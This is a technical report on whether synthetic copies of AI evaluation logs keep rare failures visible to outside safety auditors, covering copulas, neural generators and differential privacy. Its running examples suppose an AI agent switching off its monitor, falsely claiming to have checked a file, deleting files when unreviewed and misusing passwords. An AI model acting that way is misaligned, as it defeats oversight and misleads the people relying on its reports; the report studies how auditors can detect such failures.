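For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever the correlation *r* is below 1. If the first column has a normal score of *x*, the second has a mean score of *rx*, and it reaches *x* only if it exceeds that mean by at least *x*√((1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)) standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that it does is 4.2% when *x* is 3 and 0.2% when *x* is 5. This chance approaches zero as *x* grows, and λ is twice its limit.

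To sample from a *t* copula, by contrast, a program draws correlated normal scores and then divides all the scores in a row by the same random number. When that number is small, every column becomes extreme at once. Lowering a setting called the degrees of freedom makes this happen more often. At a correlation of 0.5, Pappadà gives a λ of 0.08 for ten degrees of freedom, 0.25 for four and 0.39 for two. Even with a correlation of zero, λ is 0.08 at four degrees of freedom.

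A coefficient of zero doesn't mean that the columns are independent, as *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out. The difference is clear at any threshold that an auditor could actually use. McNeil, Frey and Embrechts tabulate the probabilities in their textbook *Quantitative Risk Management*. For two columns with a correlation of 0.5, their figures imply these numbers of runs per 100,000:

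| Both values are in the top | Independent columns | Gaussian copula | *t* copula, four degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 1,210 | 1,680 |
| 1% | 10 | 129 | 286 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 5 | 26 |

A Gaussian copula therefore keeps much of the link between extremes. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* likewise finds that its Gaussian copula produces joint high values far more often than independence would, and increasingly so as the threshold rises. But its thresholds are quartiles, which are mild for a safety audit. If the original data behave like the *t* copula in the table, a Gaussian copy understates the frequency of joint extremes by a factor of 1.4 at the top 5% and almost five at the top 0.1%.

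More columns widen the gap. Pappadà considers five investments whose daily losses have a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, and asks how often all five fall in their worst 1% on the same day. This happens once in 51.4 years with a Gaussian copula and once in 5.6 years with a *t* copula with three degrees of freedom. The marginals and the rank correlations, which compare the order of the values, are the same in both cases. An auditor with only the copy could not tell which copula described the original data, but the developer could count the joint extremes directly.

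### Missing by chance

Even a perfect generator, which produces each kind of run with a probability equal to its share of the original data, omits a one-in-100,000 failure from about 37% of copies with 100,000 rows. Another 37% of copies contain the failure once, and the remaining 26% contain it at least twice, which makes it look at least twice as common as it was.

The original log is itself a sample of the model's behaviour, so a rare failure can be missed by chance either in the log or in the copy. A failure with a true rate of one in 100,000 may never have occurred in the developer's runs, in which case a faithful generator has nothing to copy. Across both stages, the chance that such a failure is missing from the copy is exp(*e*⁻¹ − 1), or about 53%.

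The developer can easily make omissions in the second draw less likely by releasing a larger copy. With a million rows, the chance of omitting a failure that appears once in the log falls to about one in 22,000. Even a copy of 100,000 rows is very unlikely to omit password misuse by chance, because the log contains 59 cases of it.

### Dropped by the generator

A neural generator may leave out an entire cluster of similar records, a failure researchers call mode dropping. It can affect common records too, but rare ones are more vulnerable because the training data contains few examples of them.

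In a GAN, the absence of an uncommon kind of row barely affects the critic's score, partly because the critic processes only a small batch of rows at a time. If each batch has 500 rows drawn at random from the example log, the run with the monitor switched off appears in one batch in 200. At least one of the 12 runs in which the model falsely said it had checked the refund policy appears in about one batch in 17. CTGAN's extra training on uncommon labels cannot help preserve these 12 runs because they have the most common label, "none".

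Other generators learn by maximising likelihood, which means making the real rows as probable as possible. This discourages them from giving any real row a probability of zero, but the penalty for making a rare row too rare is tiny. If a generator gives a one-in-100,000 failure a tenth of its true probability, the average log-likelihood per row falls by ln(10)/100,000, or about 0.000023. A slight improvement in how the generator describes ordinary refunds would more than make up for that loss.

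Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, write that training generally favours accuracy where records are dense and gives limited support where they are sparse. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), a survey of generators for tables, warns that a copy missing rare events can be useless in practice, and recommends that evaluations report how well a copy covers the rare classes as well as its overall fidelity.

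### Failures that never happened

A copy can also contain failures that are absent from the original data. In the file-deletion example, the copy matches the overall failure rate, so the 20 failures that leave their true setting appear in other settings instead. An auditor who examined the copy would find file deletions during routine work, where the real model never deleted files.

Generators also create impossible rows. *Dependency-aware synthetic tabular data generation* (2025) reports that existing generators have trouble preserving two kinds of rule. In a functional dependency, the value in one column determines the value in another, as when a tool's name determines the permissions it needs. In a logical dependency, the value in one column limits the values allowed in another. A row that records password misuse in a run without tools would break a logical dependency.

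Even a low error rate can hide a rare failure among invented ones. If the generator makes up an alarming combination in one row out of 2,000, a copy of 100,000 rows has about 50 such rows. If the copy also contains the one real case, an auditor who picks an alarming row at random has about a 2% chance of finding it. Only the developer can tell which row is real, by searching the original data for each combination.

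Adding rules to the generator reduces the number of impossible rows, but it can also remove safety failures, which are often events that were supposed to be impossible. For example, if the developer adds a rule that the monitor runs throughout every task, the rule stops the generator from producing fake runs with the monitor switched off, but it also removes the real run in which that happened.

### Remedies for failures with a name

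Oversampling makes a rare failure count for more in the generator's training, by repeating its examples or giving them more weight. CTGAN's method of picking rare labels is one form of this. Oversampling could help a lot with the 20 file deletions, because the network would train on the failure and its setting together many times and could learn the link between them. The developer must then return the failure to its true rate when it produces the copy, or publish the weights so that the auditor can do so.

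Creating extra examples of a rare failure works only if someone has already labelled that failure, and it adds no new facts about it. Some methods create the examples by averaging pairs of known cases, which is reasonable if everything between two failures is also a failure. If an AI deletes a file after 10 commands in one case and after 50 in another, a similar failure may well exist at 30. But there may be no sensible midpoint between misusing a password in an email account and misusing one in a payroll system.

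Conditional sampling normally requires the same knowledge, because an auditor cannot request runs with a failure that has no label. The auditor could instead request runs by context, for instance 10,000 in which the prompt said that nobody would review the work, and look for anything unusual. Nobody would need to suspect file deletion, but the generator would need to have kept the link between that context and the failure. With the weak correlation calculated above, the 10,000 runs would contain about 2 file deletions, whereas the true rate of 10% would give 1,000.

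### Remedies for extreme numbers

Extreme-value models take a different approach, which does not depend on a failure label. The developer chooses a high threshold *u* for one column and fits a separate curve to the values above it. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(*X* > *u* + *y* | *X* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ*y*/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. The rest of the column can keep its observed distribution.

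Suppose 1,000 runs each issue more than 100 commands, and β is 20. If ξ is 0.5, the formula predicts that about 8 of them issue more than 500. If ξ is 0.3, it predicts between one and two. The developer has to estimate ξ from the few largest values, so the predicted number of very extreme runs is uncertain even when the method is sound.

This method can keep a failure that nobody has named if the failure produces an extreme number in a recorded column. A model stuck in a loop might issue thousands of commands, and an auditor could notice the long tail in the command counts even if no run is labeled "stuck in a loop". The auditor would not be able to tell from the copy what the model was doing during those runs.

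Quantile regression also preserves tails and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It estimates chosen percentiles of one column from the values of the others. *Differentially Private Synthetic Heavy-tailed Data* (Tran, Reimherr and Slavković, 2023) describes an early version that fits the 0.1st percentile, every whole percentile from the 1st to the 99th, and the 99.9th. For each new row, the program picks a random percentile and interpolates between the fitted ones. In a log of 100,000 runs, the 100 largest values lie above the highest fitted percentile, so the method does not directly estimate values for the runs an auditor may care about most.

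Tran and colleagues wanted a better public version of the US Census Bureau's database of businesses, in which a few firms are far larger than the rest. They say a useful copy must preserve this tail, but the records in it are isolated and hardest to protect. An earlier method reduced the influence of risky records on the copy and so lost information about the tail. Earlier work with quantile regression preserved the tail well but offered no formal guarantee of privacy, so they set out to add one.

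There is little evidence on how extreme-value methods perform on real tables. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, found that all the tabular datasets used in research on these methods were artificial. One is a mixture of eight bell-curve clusters in two dimensions, with rare events defined as extreme values of one variable. Artificial data is useful because researchers know the true tail, but it cannot show whether a method would work on an agent log, where most columns are categories and a failure may have nothing to do with how large a value is.

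### Heavy-tailed generators

Neural generators have particular difficulty with extreme numbers because of how they work. Most of them pass random noise from a bell curve through a network. The network is usually a Lipschitz function, meaning that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than a fixed constant *L* times that distance.

*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives a common definition, under which a variable *X* is heavy-tailed if the mean of exp(*sX*) is infinite for every *s* above zero. Roughly, large values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. Bell curves have light tails. In *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2019) proved that a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, produces output with tails similar to those of its input. It therefore cannot turn bell-curve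 noise into heavy-tailed data, because the output can only be far from the centre if the noise was, and very large values of bell-curve noise are very rare.

*Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the bound in numbers. If *Y* is one column of the output and *m* is its median, then

P(|*Y* − *m*| > *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−*t*²/2*L*²)

If *L* is 20 commands per unit of noise, at most one row in about 130,000 can lie more than 100 commands from the median. At 200 commands, the limit is about 4 in 10²², so in practice no copy would contain such a row. With a heavy tail whose probability falls as the inverse square of the distance, doubling the distance would make such runs only four times rarer.

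The same bound applies to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many steps. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (2026) notes that the standard building blocks of neural networks are all Lipschitz, so the bound also applies to ordinary normalizing flows, which transform noise through a series of reversible steps. According to *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (2025), neither more training data nor a larger network removes it.

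Switching to uniform noise makes the problem worse, because uniform noise has a maximum and so the output must have one too. *Pareto GAN* (2021) demonstrates this with a GAN trained on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, which are bell-shaped but have very heavy tails. Every value the GAN produced lay between −15 and 15, whereas about 4% of the values from a single standard Cauchy distribution fall outside that range.

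The theorem matters to an auditor mainly for quantities with no natural ceiling, such as money lost or commands issued, and for estimates of how much worse the worst case could be. It concerns values far beyond the data, and a network with a large enough *L* can reproduce the extremes in any particular log. It does not apply to a score that runs from 0 to 100, since a bounded column cannot have a heavy tail, and it does not explain why a generator drops a failure label.

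Researchers have two ways around the barrier. They can start from heavier-tailed noise, and Jaini and colleagues let the generator learn how heavy the tails should be. They can also use a map that is not Lipschitz, as *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* does. Neither method requires anyone to name the failure in advance, but the failure must again appear as a large number in some column. Such a generator will also produce values larger than any in the original data. A synthetic run with 50,000 commands may be a reasonable estimate of what the evaluated model could do, or it may be another invented failure.

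### Failures with neither a label nor an extreme value

All of these methods would fail on the 12 refund runs, which differ from the other runs only in that the model said it had read a file when it had not.

A copy of the table could preserve that feature only if the table recorded it, for example with one column for files opened and another for what the reply claimed. Without those columns, even a perfectly accurate generator would reproduce 12 clean runs. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* raises the same problem for fraud records, where some transactions marked as honest may be undetected frauds that an accurate copy would also mark as honest.

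If the log had enough columns, it would record the failure as a combination of values that are each ordinary. The developer could try to preserve every combination in case one of them mattered. But a log with 30 yes/no columns has 4,060 sets of three columns and 27,405 sets of four, and many of the combinations within them would occur in only a few runs. A copy that reproduced them all would nearly reproduce the individual runs, which the developer made the copy to avoid releasing.

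## What does differential privacy protect, and what does it do to rare failures?

Differential privacy limits how much a synthetic copy can reveal about any single run, which the Gaussian copula and CTGAN methods do not. It guarantees that adding or removing one protected record barely changes the probability of any output. This makes an auditor's job harder, because the same guarantee limits what the copy can reveal about a failure that happened in only one run.

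### The definition

Differential privacy is a property of the program that makes the copy. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, give the usual definition. A randomised program *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

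Let *D* be the example log of 100,000 runs, and let *D*′ be the same log without the one run in which the model switched off its monitor. Let *S* be the set of all possible copies that contain a run in which the model switches off its monitor. Suppose that ε is 1, δ is 0, and the program produces a copy in *S* from *D*′ 5% of the time. Then it produces one from *D* at most *e* × 5% of the time, which is about 13.6%.

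A smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Ponomareva and colleagues regard the protection as strong when epsilon is below 1 and reasonable when it is below 10. The second number, δ, allows a small departure from this bound. A program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so δ has to be well below one divided by the number of records. One common choice sets δ at about 1 in 316,000 for the example log. Researchers call the guarantee pure differential privacy when δ is zero.

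*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that the guarantee also covers whatever anyone later computes from the copy. A later calculation uses only the copy, so if two logs produce a given copy with similar probabilities, they also produce any given result with similar probabilities. A developer can therefore draw a million rows from a private generator without weakening the privacy guarantee. A larger copy from an ordinary generator is less likely to omit a rare failure by chance. But extra rows from a private generator do not help an auditor get around the limit, because the program adds its noise while fitting the generator, and more rows only reproduce the same noisy model in finer detail.

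Privacy losses from separate releases from the same log add up, so four copies with an epsilon of 1 each have a combined epsilon of up to 4.

### What counts as one record

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one protected record, such as a transcript, a user or a red-teamer. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting whole users where possible, because one person's conversations may all mention the same bank account. If the unit is a user account, an epsilon of 1 becomes 2 for someone with two accounts. In general, the epsilon for a group of *k* units is *k* × ε.

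Suppose 50 red-teamers wrote the 10,000 attacks in the example log, 200 each. If the unit is a transcript, the program has to hide the influence of one attack. If the unit is a red-teamer, it has to hide the influence of all 200 of that person's attacks, and it has only 50 units to learn from. Ponomareva and colleagues say that training a large language model privately on such data typically takes at least tens of thousands of units.

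### The limit on an auditor

An auditor can use a differentially private copy to test whether a failure occurred in the original data. Any such test has a false-alarm rate *a*, the chance of reporting a failure that never happened, and a power *p*, the chance of detecting one that did. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that the privacy guarantee means every such test must produce either many false alarms or many misses.

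The exact limit takes two steps to derive. Suppose that *k* units contain the failure, and compare the log with one that lacks those units. Removing one unit changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so removing all *k* changes it by at most *e*^(*k*ε). Applied to the outputs that trigger the auditor's alarm, this gives

*p* ≤ *a* × *e*^(*k*ε)

Applied to the outputs that do not trigger it, the same rule gives 1 − *a* ≤ (1 − *p*) × *e*^(*k*ε), or

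*p* ≤ 1 − (1 − *a*) × *e*^(−*k*ε)

The power cannot exceed the smaller of the two values. For an auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%, the highest possible power is:

| Epsilon | Failure in 1 unit | 2 units | 5 units | 59 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 37% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With an epsilon of 1, the guarantee hides a single failure but still allows the copy to reveal several. The guarantee sets only an upper limit on what a copy can reveal, and a copy may reveal far less if its generator never recorded the relevant pattern. With an epsilon of 3 or more, the guarantee hardly limits what an auditor can learn about even a single failure, so if such a copy lacks the failure, the likely cause is the choice of generator or the amount of noise it added.

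The limit depends heavily on the unit of privacy. Suppose the model leaked a password in five transcripts. If the unit is a transcript, *k* is 5 and the limit is 99%. If the unit is a red-teamer and one red-teamer found all five leaks, *k* is 1 and the limit drops to 13.6%. One person could easily find all five, because a red-teamer who discovers a weakness will usually try it again.

The limit also affects what an auditor can conclude from a failure that appears in the copy. With pure differential privacy and an epsilon of 1, no output can multiply the odds that one particular unit was in the log by more than 2.7. An auditor who thought it 10% likely that the model had once switched off its monitor could raise that estimate to at most 23%.

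These figures compare the log with one that lacks the failed runs. An auditor might prefer to compare it with a log in which the same runs ended safely. Replacing a failed run with a safe one counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. For a single failure, the limit then rises from 13.6% to 37%, unless the developer uses a stricter definition that counts a replacement as one change.

### Noisy counts

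The simplest private release is a count plus random noise. If one unit can change the count by at most 1, the program can add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails. With a scale of *b*, the noise exceeds a positive number *t* with probability ½*e*^(−*t*/*b*). A scale of 1/ε satisfies pure differential privacy.

Suppose the log contains five labelled failures, each in a different unit, and the noise scale is 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, so the published count will usually lie between 3 and 7. An auditor who raises the alarm when the count exceeds 2.3 has a false-alarm rate of 5% and detects the five failures 97% of the time. The same auditor would detect two failures 37% of the time and one failure 13.6% of the time. These last two rates are the theoretical maximums for any private release at that false-alarm rate.

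If the protected unit is a red-teamer who may have found up to five failures, the noise needs a scale of 5. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor must raise the threshold to 11.5, and the chance of detecting five failures found by one person falls to 13.6%, as the general limit requires.

A count works only if someone has named the failure and can identify the runs that contain it. A noisy count would reveal the 12 false claims about the refund policy only if someone thought to ask how many replies mentioned a check when the model had not opened the file. A full copy is attractive because auditors might be able to use it to answer questions that nobody asked in advance.

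### The price of a full copy

The most direct way to make a private copy is to count how often every possible combination of values occurs, add noise to each count, and generate rows in those proportions. This method can preserve a failure that nobody has labelled, provided that the columns record what happened. For example, if a table has 1,000 possible combinations, epsilon is 1, and 12 runs share an otherwise unused combination, their noisy count will almost certainly stand out, because there is only a 0.3% chance that at least one empty combination receives a count above 12.

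The method fails when the table has many columns. Thirty yes/no columns have about 1.07 billion possible combinations. Noise alone would give about 3,300 empty combinations a count above 12, and the auditor could not tell them from combinations that really occurred.

Practical methods therefore count combinations of only one, two or three columns at a time. Researchers call these small tables "marginals" and the methods "marginal-based". But each table uses up some of the epsilon, or privacy budget. A log with 30 columns has 30 single-column tables and 435 two-column tables. If the developer splits an epsilon of 1 equally among all 465, the Laplace noise in every count has a scale of 465 and a standard deviation of about 660. This noise hides the 59 runs with misused passwords and makes even the 940 cases of harmful help hard to detect.

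Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, works better for large numbers of tables because it grows only with the square root of their number. It requires a δ greater than zero. With the δ given above, the standard deviation is about 86, so the 940 cases still stand out from the noise, but the 59 are still lost in it.

### PrivBayes

One way to save privacy budget is to measure only the tables that matter most. *Privbayes* (Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues, 2014) introduced such a method because earlier private methods added so much noise to tables with many columns that it swamped the data. Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2021) entered a later version, described in *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks*, in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST.

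PrivBayes first scores how strongly each pair of columns is related. The score is the largest gap between the number of runs that combine certain values and the number expected if the columns were independent. One run can change the score by at most 2. The program adds Gaussian noise to the scores and uses the noisy scores to build a network, in which each column depends on a few others called its parents.

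Second, the program counts each combination of values in a column and its parents, and adds noise to the counts. Some counts become negative, so the program sets those to zero and rescales the rest. Finally, it generates rows one column at a time, drawing each value according to the values already chosen for the parents.

Rare failures can disappear in the first step. In the file-deletion example, where all 20 deletions came from the 200 unreviewed runs, the score for the deletion and review columns is about 20. Two common columns can score as high as 25,000. Suppose the log has five columns and the program uses its whole epsilon of 1 on the ten scores. The noise in each score then has a standard deviation of about 25, which is more than any pair involving file deletion could score. The program therefore chooses the deletion column's parents largely by chance. If the network omits the link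 to unreviewed work, the copy spreads the deletions across other kinds of run.

The second step can erase small groups even when the network is right. In an example from Bao and colleagues, noise shrinks one age group from six people to three and removes another that had one person. Setting negative counts to zero also creates rows that never existed, because it removes only the negative errors. If a table has 1,000 empty combinations and the noise has a standard deviation of 16, the program adds about 6,400 invented runs to the 100,000 real ones before rescaling.

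### Choosing what to measure

Ponomareva and colleagues place PrivBayes in a larger family of methods that select some small tables, measure them with noise, estimate a joint distribution that fits the measurements, and generate rows from it. Only the first two steps use the original data, so developers can make the estimation as elaborate as they like without weakening privacy. But they can't rely on any estimation method to restore a pattern that the program did not measure.

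MST, one member of the family, connects all the columns in a tree by choosing strongly related pairs. A more recent method, AIM, works in rounds. It compares its current model with the original data, favours tables that the model reproduces badly, measures one, and updates the model. Apart from the noise that keeps this choice private, the score for each candidate table is

*w* × (error − √(2/π) × σ × number of cells)

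The error is the sum of the differences between the real counts and the model's counts, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *w* is a weight for how much the user cares about the table. The subtracted term is the expected error that the noise would add.

In the file-deletion example, a model that treats the two columns as independent is off by about 20 runs in each of four cells, for a total error of 80. If σ is 16, the subtracted term is 51 and the score is 29 times *w*. A table in which the model misplaces thousands of ordinary refunds would score far higher at the same weight. With only 12 deletions, the error would be 48 and the score would be negative, so a measurement would be expected to add more error than it removed.

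An auditor could use the weights by asking the developer to prioritize every pair of columns that includes the failure column. A log with 30 columns has 29 such pairs, and measuring only those cuts the Gaussian noise per count from about 86 to about 22. The 59 password runs may then be visible, along with some of their context. But the copy would lose most of the relationships among the other columns, where an unlabelled failure would appear.

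Neural generators present a similar conflict. Developers can train them privately by limiting how much each record can change the network at each step and adding noise to the combined change. But the privacy loss depends partly on how often the program picks a record. CTGAN deliberately picks rare labels more often, so in the example log it would train on each password run about 75 times as often as on the average run. This sampling helps an ordinary generator learn a rare failure, but a private generator that used it would need more noise to give the records of that failure the same protection.

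### Labels that occur only a few times

A private program must also select which labels can appear in the copy. Rodriguez and Howe (2018) prove in *Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Datasets Over Weakly Constrained Domains* that a program with pure differential privacy cannot restrict itself to labels found in the data unless it always returns none. If "monitor switched off" could appear only when some run had that label, its appearance would prove that such a run existed.

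Their program therefore sometimes includes labels that never occurred, and drops every label whose noisy count is below a threshold:

τ = −(1/ε) × ln(2(1 − ρ^(1/*m*)))

*m* is the number of possible labels, and ρ is the desired probability that the copy contains no invented labels. Suppose staff may use any pair of English words as a label, so *m* is 29.4 billion, and ρ is 90%. With an epsilon of 1, the threshold is about 26. Harmful help and password misuse pass it easily, but the single run with the monitor switched off does not. With an epsilon of 0.1, the threshold is about 257, so password misuse also disappears. Rodriguez and Howe saw this effect when they tested the program on census records. At a very low epsilon, demanding fewer invented labels removed much of the tail of rare values in a column of employment types.

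A developer can avoid the threshold by fixing a list of labels without looking at the data. The program then publishes a noisy count for each label on the list, including those nobody used. This method favours failures the safety team expected. The developer cannot add a label that an employee coined after reading a surprising transcript, because its presence on the list would reveal that the transcript existed.

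### Preserving the tail

Some private methods aim to preserve extreme values. Tran and colleagues, who use quantile regression to make synthetic copies of business records, estimate each percentile by drawing a random value that is likely to be close to the true one. The early version of their method, which had no formal privacy guarantee, fitted 101 percentiles. A private program that estimated 101 percentiles separately would have only about 1% of the privacy budget for each. With a total epsilon of 1, each estimate could easily be off by 100 places in the ranking. An error of that size hardly matters for the median of 100,000 runs, but only 100 of those runs lie above the 99.9th percentile.

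Their solution uses the order of the percentiles and the tendency of neighbouring ones to be close. One version estimates them in sequence, and another fits new estimates between earlier ones. Each result narrows the range for the next, so an estimate made with a small share of the privacy budget is less likely to be far off. In their tests, both versions produced more useful copies than estimating each percentile separately with the same epsilon.

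For an agent log, this approach could show that one run in 1,000 issues more than 500 commands, since about 100 runs support that figure. It cannot reliably report that a single run issued 50,000 commands, because differential privacy requires that removing any one run barely change the output.

### Protecting outliers

There is also a case for giving unusual records less influence on the copy. Zhao and colleagues observe that people with rare combinations of attributes are the hardest to model accurately and the easiest to identify. *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks that try to reconstruct people's data from a release, found that copies from one diffusion generator exposed outliers 3.4 times as much as typical people.

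Asiaee, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a two-stage method in *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data*. The program first uses a tenth of the privacy budget to produce noisy counts for each column, then uses those counts to score how rare each record's values are. In the second stage, it gives the most unusual records a weight below 1 when calculating the statistics for the generator. With an epsilon of 1, a record with a weight of 0.2 has an individual epsilon of about 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.28. This lowers the maximum power for detecting that record from 13.6% to about 6.6%.

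The same weight would make the 59 password runs count as about 12, so they would appear in the copy at about a fifth of their real rate. The 12 false refund claims would probably keep their full weight, because every value in their rows is common. The method therefore suppresses the rare failures that have a label and doesn't help the copy keep the others.

Asiaee and colleagues tested it with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the original data. They measured the attacker's advantage on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means ranking every member above every non-member. On simulated data with planted outliers and an epsilon of 4, the advantage against the most unusual tenth of records fell from 0.760 to 0.728. On real data, the method helped modestly with breast cancer records at the higher epsilons, but not consistently with census or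 credit records. The gains were small even where the method helped, and they warn that it may make copies less accurate for minorities.

The argument for protecting outliers is still serious for the 70,000 user requests, because a record that stands out may belong to someone with a rare illness whose conversation contains no failure. But the method also removes much of what a safety auditor needs. The developer could leave the failure column out of the rarity score, so that a run does not get less weight merely because the model misbehaved. A person whose other details are unusual would still get the extra protection.

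The developer could also publish the failure counts separately. Each run has only one failure label, so if the privacy unit is a run, one share of the privacy budget covers all the counts. With a list of labels fixed in advance and an epsilon of 0.2, the published count for password misuse would be 59 plus noise with a standard deviation of about 7, leaving an epsilon of 0.8 for the synthetic copy. The single run with the monitor switched off would stay hidden, as it would in any release with an epsilon that low.

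## What did experiments find when analysts worked from synthetic copies?

Researchers test a synthetic copy by running the same analysis on the original data and on the copy, then comparing the results. These tests used data on patients, people on parole and people who need health insurance. The copies' results ranged from nearly identical to badly wrong. Copies reproduced the main findings of most of the medical studies below, but understated the racial gaps in a simulated audit of two prediction models.

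### Repeating medical studies

El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, took one question from each of three health datasets:

- whether a blocked bowel at diagnosis affects five-year survival from colon cancer
- whether sex is linked to poor heart health in a Canadian survey
- whether sex is linked to medical complications after colon surgery in Denmark

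The researchers drew 1,000 random samples from each of the three datasets, with 1,420, 903 and 2,625 people per sample respectively, and fitted two generators to every sample. One was the Synthetic Data Vault's version of CTGAN, the neural network method. The other, sequential synthesis, builds a table one column at a time. It draws values for the first column, then uses decision trees to predict each later column from the ones before it.

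To allow for the random variation that a generator adds, El Emam and colleagues followed Rubin's proposal and combined the results from up to 20 copies. The combined estimate is the average over the copies, and its variance is

*T* = *v̄* × (*k*/*n* + 1/*m*)

Here *m* is the number of copies, *k* the number of rows in each copy, and *n* the number of rows in the original data. *v̄* is the average of the variances an analyst would calculate by treating each copy as real data. For one copy the same size as the original, *T* is 2*v̄*, so the correct confidence interval is 1.4 times as wide as the naive one. With ten such copies, it is only 5% wider than the naive one. Making each copy ten times longer adds little precision, because *v̄* falls to about a tenth while *k*/*n* rises tenfold.

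Sequential synthesis did well once El Emam and colleagues combined at least ten copies. In more than 80% of the samples, the copies gave the same direction of effect and statistical significance as the original data. More than 83% of the estimates fell inside the original data's 95% confidence interval, which is about what an unbiased method should achieve. A single copy without the correction gave misleading intervals. CTGAN did well on the Danish surgery records, but on the other two datasets its estimates were biased and it often missed the effect. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that they had more experience with sequential synthesis.

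Several smaller comparisons were also favourable. In *Can synthetic data be a proxy for real clinical trial data?*, Azizi, Zheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the bowel-obstruction analysis on a copy of 1,543 patients' records and concluded that copies can be a "reasonable proxy" for the real trial. Their study is not independent confirmation, because it used the same cancer trial as El Emam's and the two studies share two authors. *Can synthetic data accurately mimic oncology clinical trials?* reports that copies of five cancer trials all led to the published conclusions. The confidence intervals from copy and original overlapped by 94% and 97% in two trials, but by only 70% in another. Demuth and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main and secondary results of two multiple sclerosis trials using synthetic copies, and released both placebo groups as open data. *Analyzing Medical Research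 Results Based on Synthetic Data* compared five studies at one hospital and found that copies gave reasonably accurate estimates.

All of these analyses estimate an average effect. The copies were less reliable where the original data were sparse. In *Synthetic data as external control arms in scarce single-arm clinical trials*, survival curves from PrivBayes and CTGAN copies followed the real curve for about 25 months and then diverged from it. Usually few patients are still under observation in the last months of a trial, so that part of the curve is based on the least data.

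Some software also deletes outliers on purpose. *Synthetic data in cancer and cerebrovascular disease research* examined copies from MDClone, a commercial system that does this automatically. Five factors predicted the outcome in the synthetic copy, but only three of them did in the real records. An auditor who worked from such a copy could miss an extreme run and report a risk factor that does not exist.

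*Clinical trial data transparency should match data access to scientific purpose*, an October 2026 proposal for sharing trial data, advises against assuming that a synthetic dataset will reproduce a trial's result. It recommends supporting each intended use with evidence from the real data.

### A disease with 371 cases

Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2026) tested a much rarer outcome in *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* They repeated six published health studies on synthetic copies made by an adversarial random forest, a generator built from decision trees. The generator first shuffles the values in every column so that the columns are unrelated, then trains decision trees to distinguish the real rows from the shuffled ones. The trees divide the data into small groups within which real and shuffled rows look alike, so the columns are roughly independent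 inside each group. To make a synthetic row, the generator picks a group and draws each column's value from it separately.

By default, a group can be as small as two records, which lets the generator keep uncommon combinations that a Gaussian copula would lose. But small groups increase the privacy risk, and the method has no differential privacy guarantee. Kapar and colleagues suggest a minimum of five or ten records per group where privacy matters.

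One of the six studies asked whether birth order, mode of delivery and attendance at daycare affect the risk of type 1 diabetes. Only 371 of its 101,570 participants, or 0.37%, had the disease. The data had no column for the diagnosis, so the researchers used a rule that combined five other columns and took account of gaps in some of them. Kapar and colleagues made copies both before and after applying this rule. They then measured how much the confidence intervals from the copies overlapped with the original ones:

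| Method | Overlap, all participants | Overlap, analysis of cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the 19 original columns, then identify the cases | 71% | 44% |
| Identify the cases, then copy the eight columns needed | 95% | 90% |

The first method resembles an audit for an unlabelled failure. The generator had no diagnosis to learn, so the copy preserved the disease only to the extent that it preserved the relationships among five separate columns. The second method resembles an audit for a labelled failure. Some of its advantage probably comes from copying fewer columns, but including the diagnosis and choosing the columns both require knowing the question before making the copy. Kapar and colleagues point out that this may not be possible when an organisation makes a copy to share with others.

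Still, an overlap of 71% is encouraging for auditors because it suggests that a generator can partly preserve a rare pattern that nobody has labelled. However, this pattern had 371 cases, and the analysts knew the rule for finding them, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown pattern would have no such rule.

Another of the six studies, with fewer cases, compared 522 people who had a heart attack at a young age with 1,191 who had not. In the real data, six people in the comparison group had high blood pressure. The typical synthetic copy had 13, and 95% of the copies had between 6 and 21. Among the heart attack patients, the number barely changed, from 131 to 124. A simple odds ratio from these counts falls from about 66 to 28. An analyst using the typical copy would still find a strong link between high blood pressure and early heart attacks, but would greatly underestimate it.

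If a safety log had the same counts, with attacks instead of patients and ordinary requests instead of the comparison group, an auditor working from the copy would conclude that the failure was twice as common in ordinary use as it really was. The copies were more accurate for somewhat larger groups. For categories of 20 to 60 people in the heart attack study, the typical copy's count was within 20% of the original.

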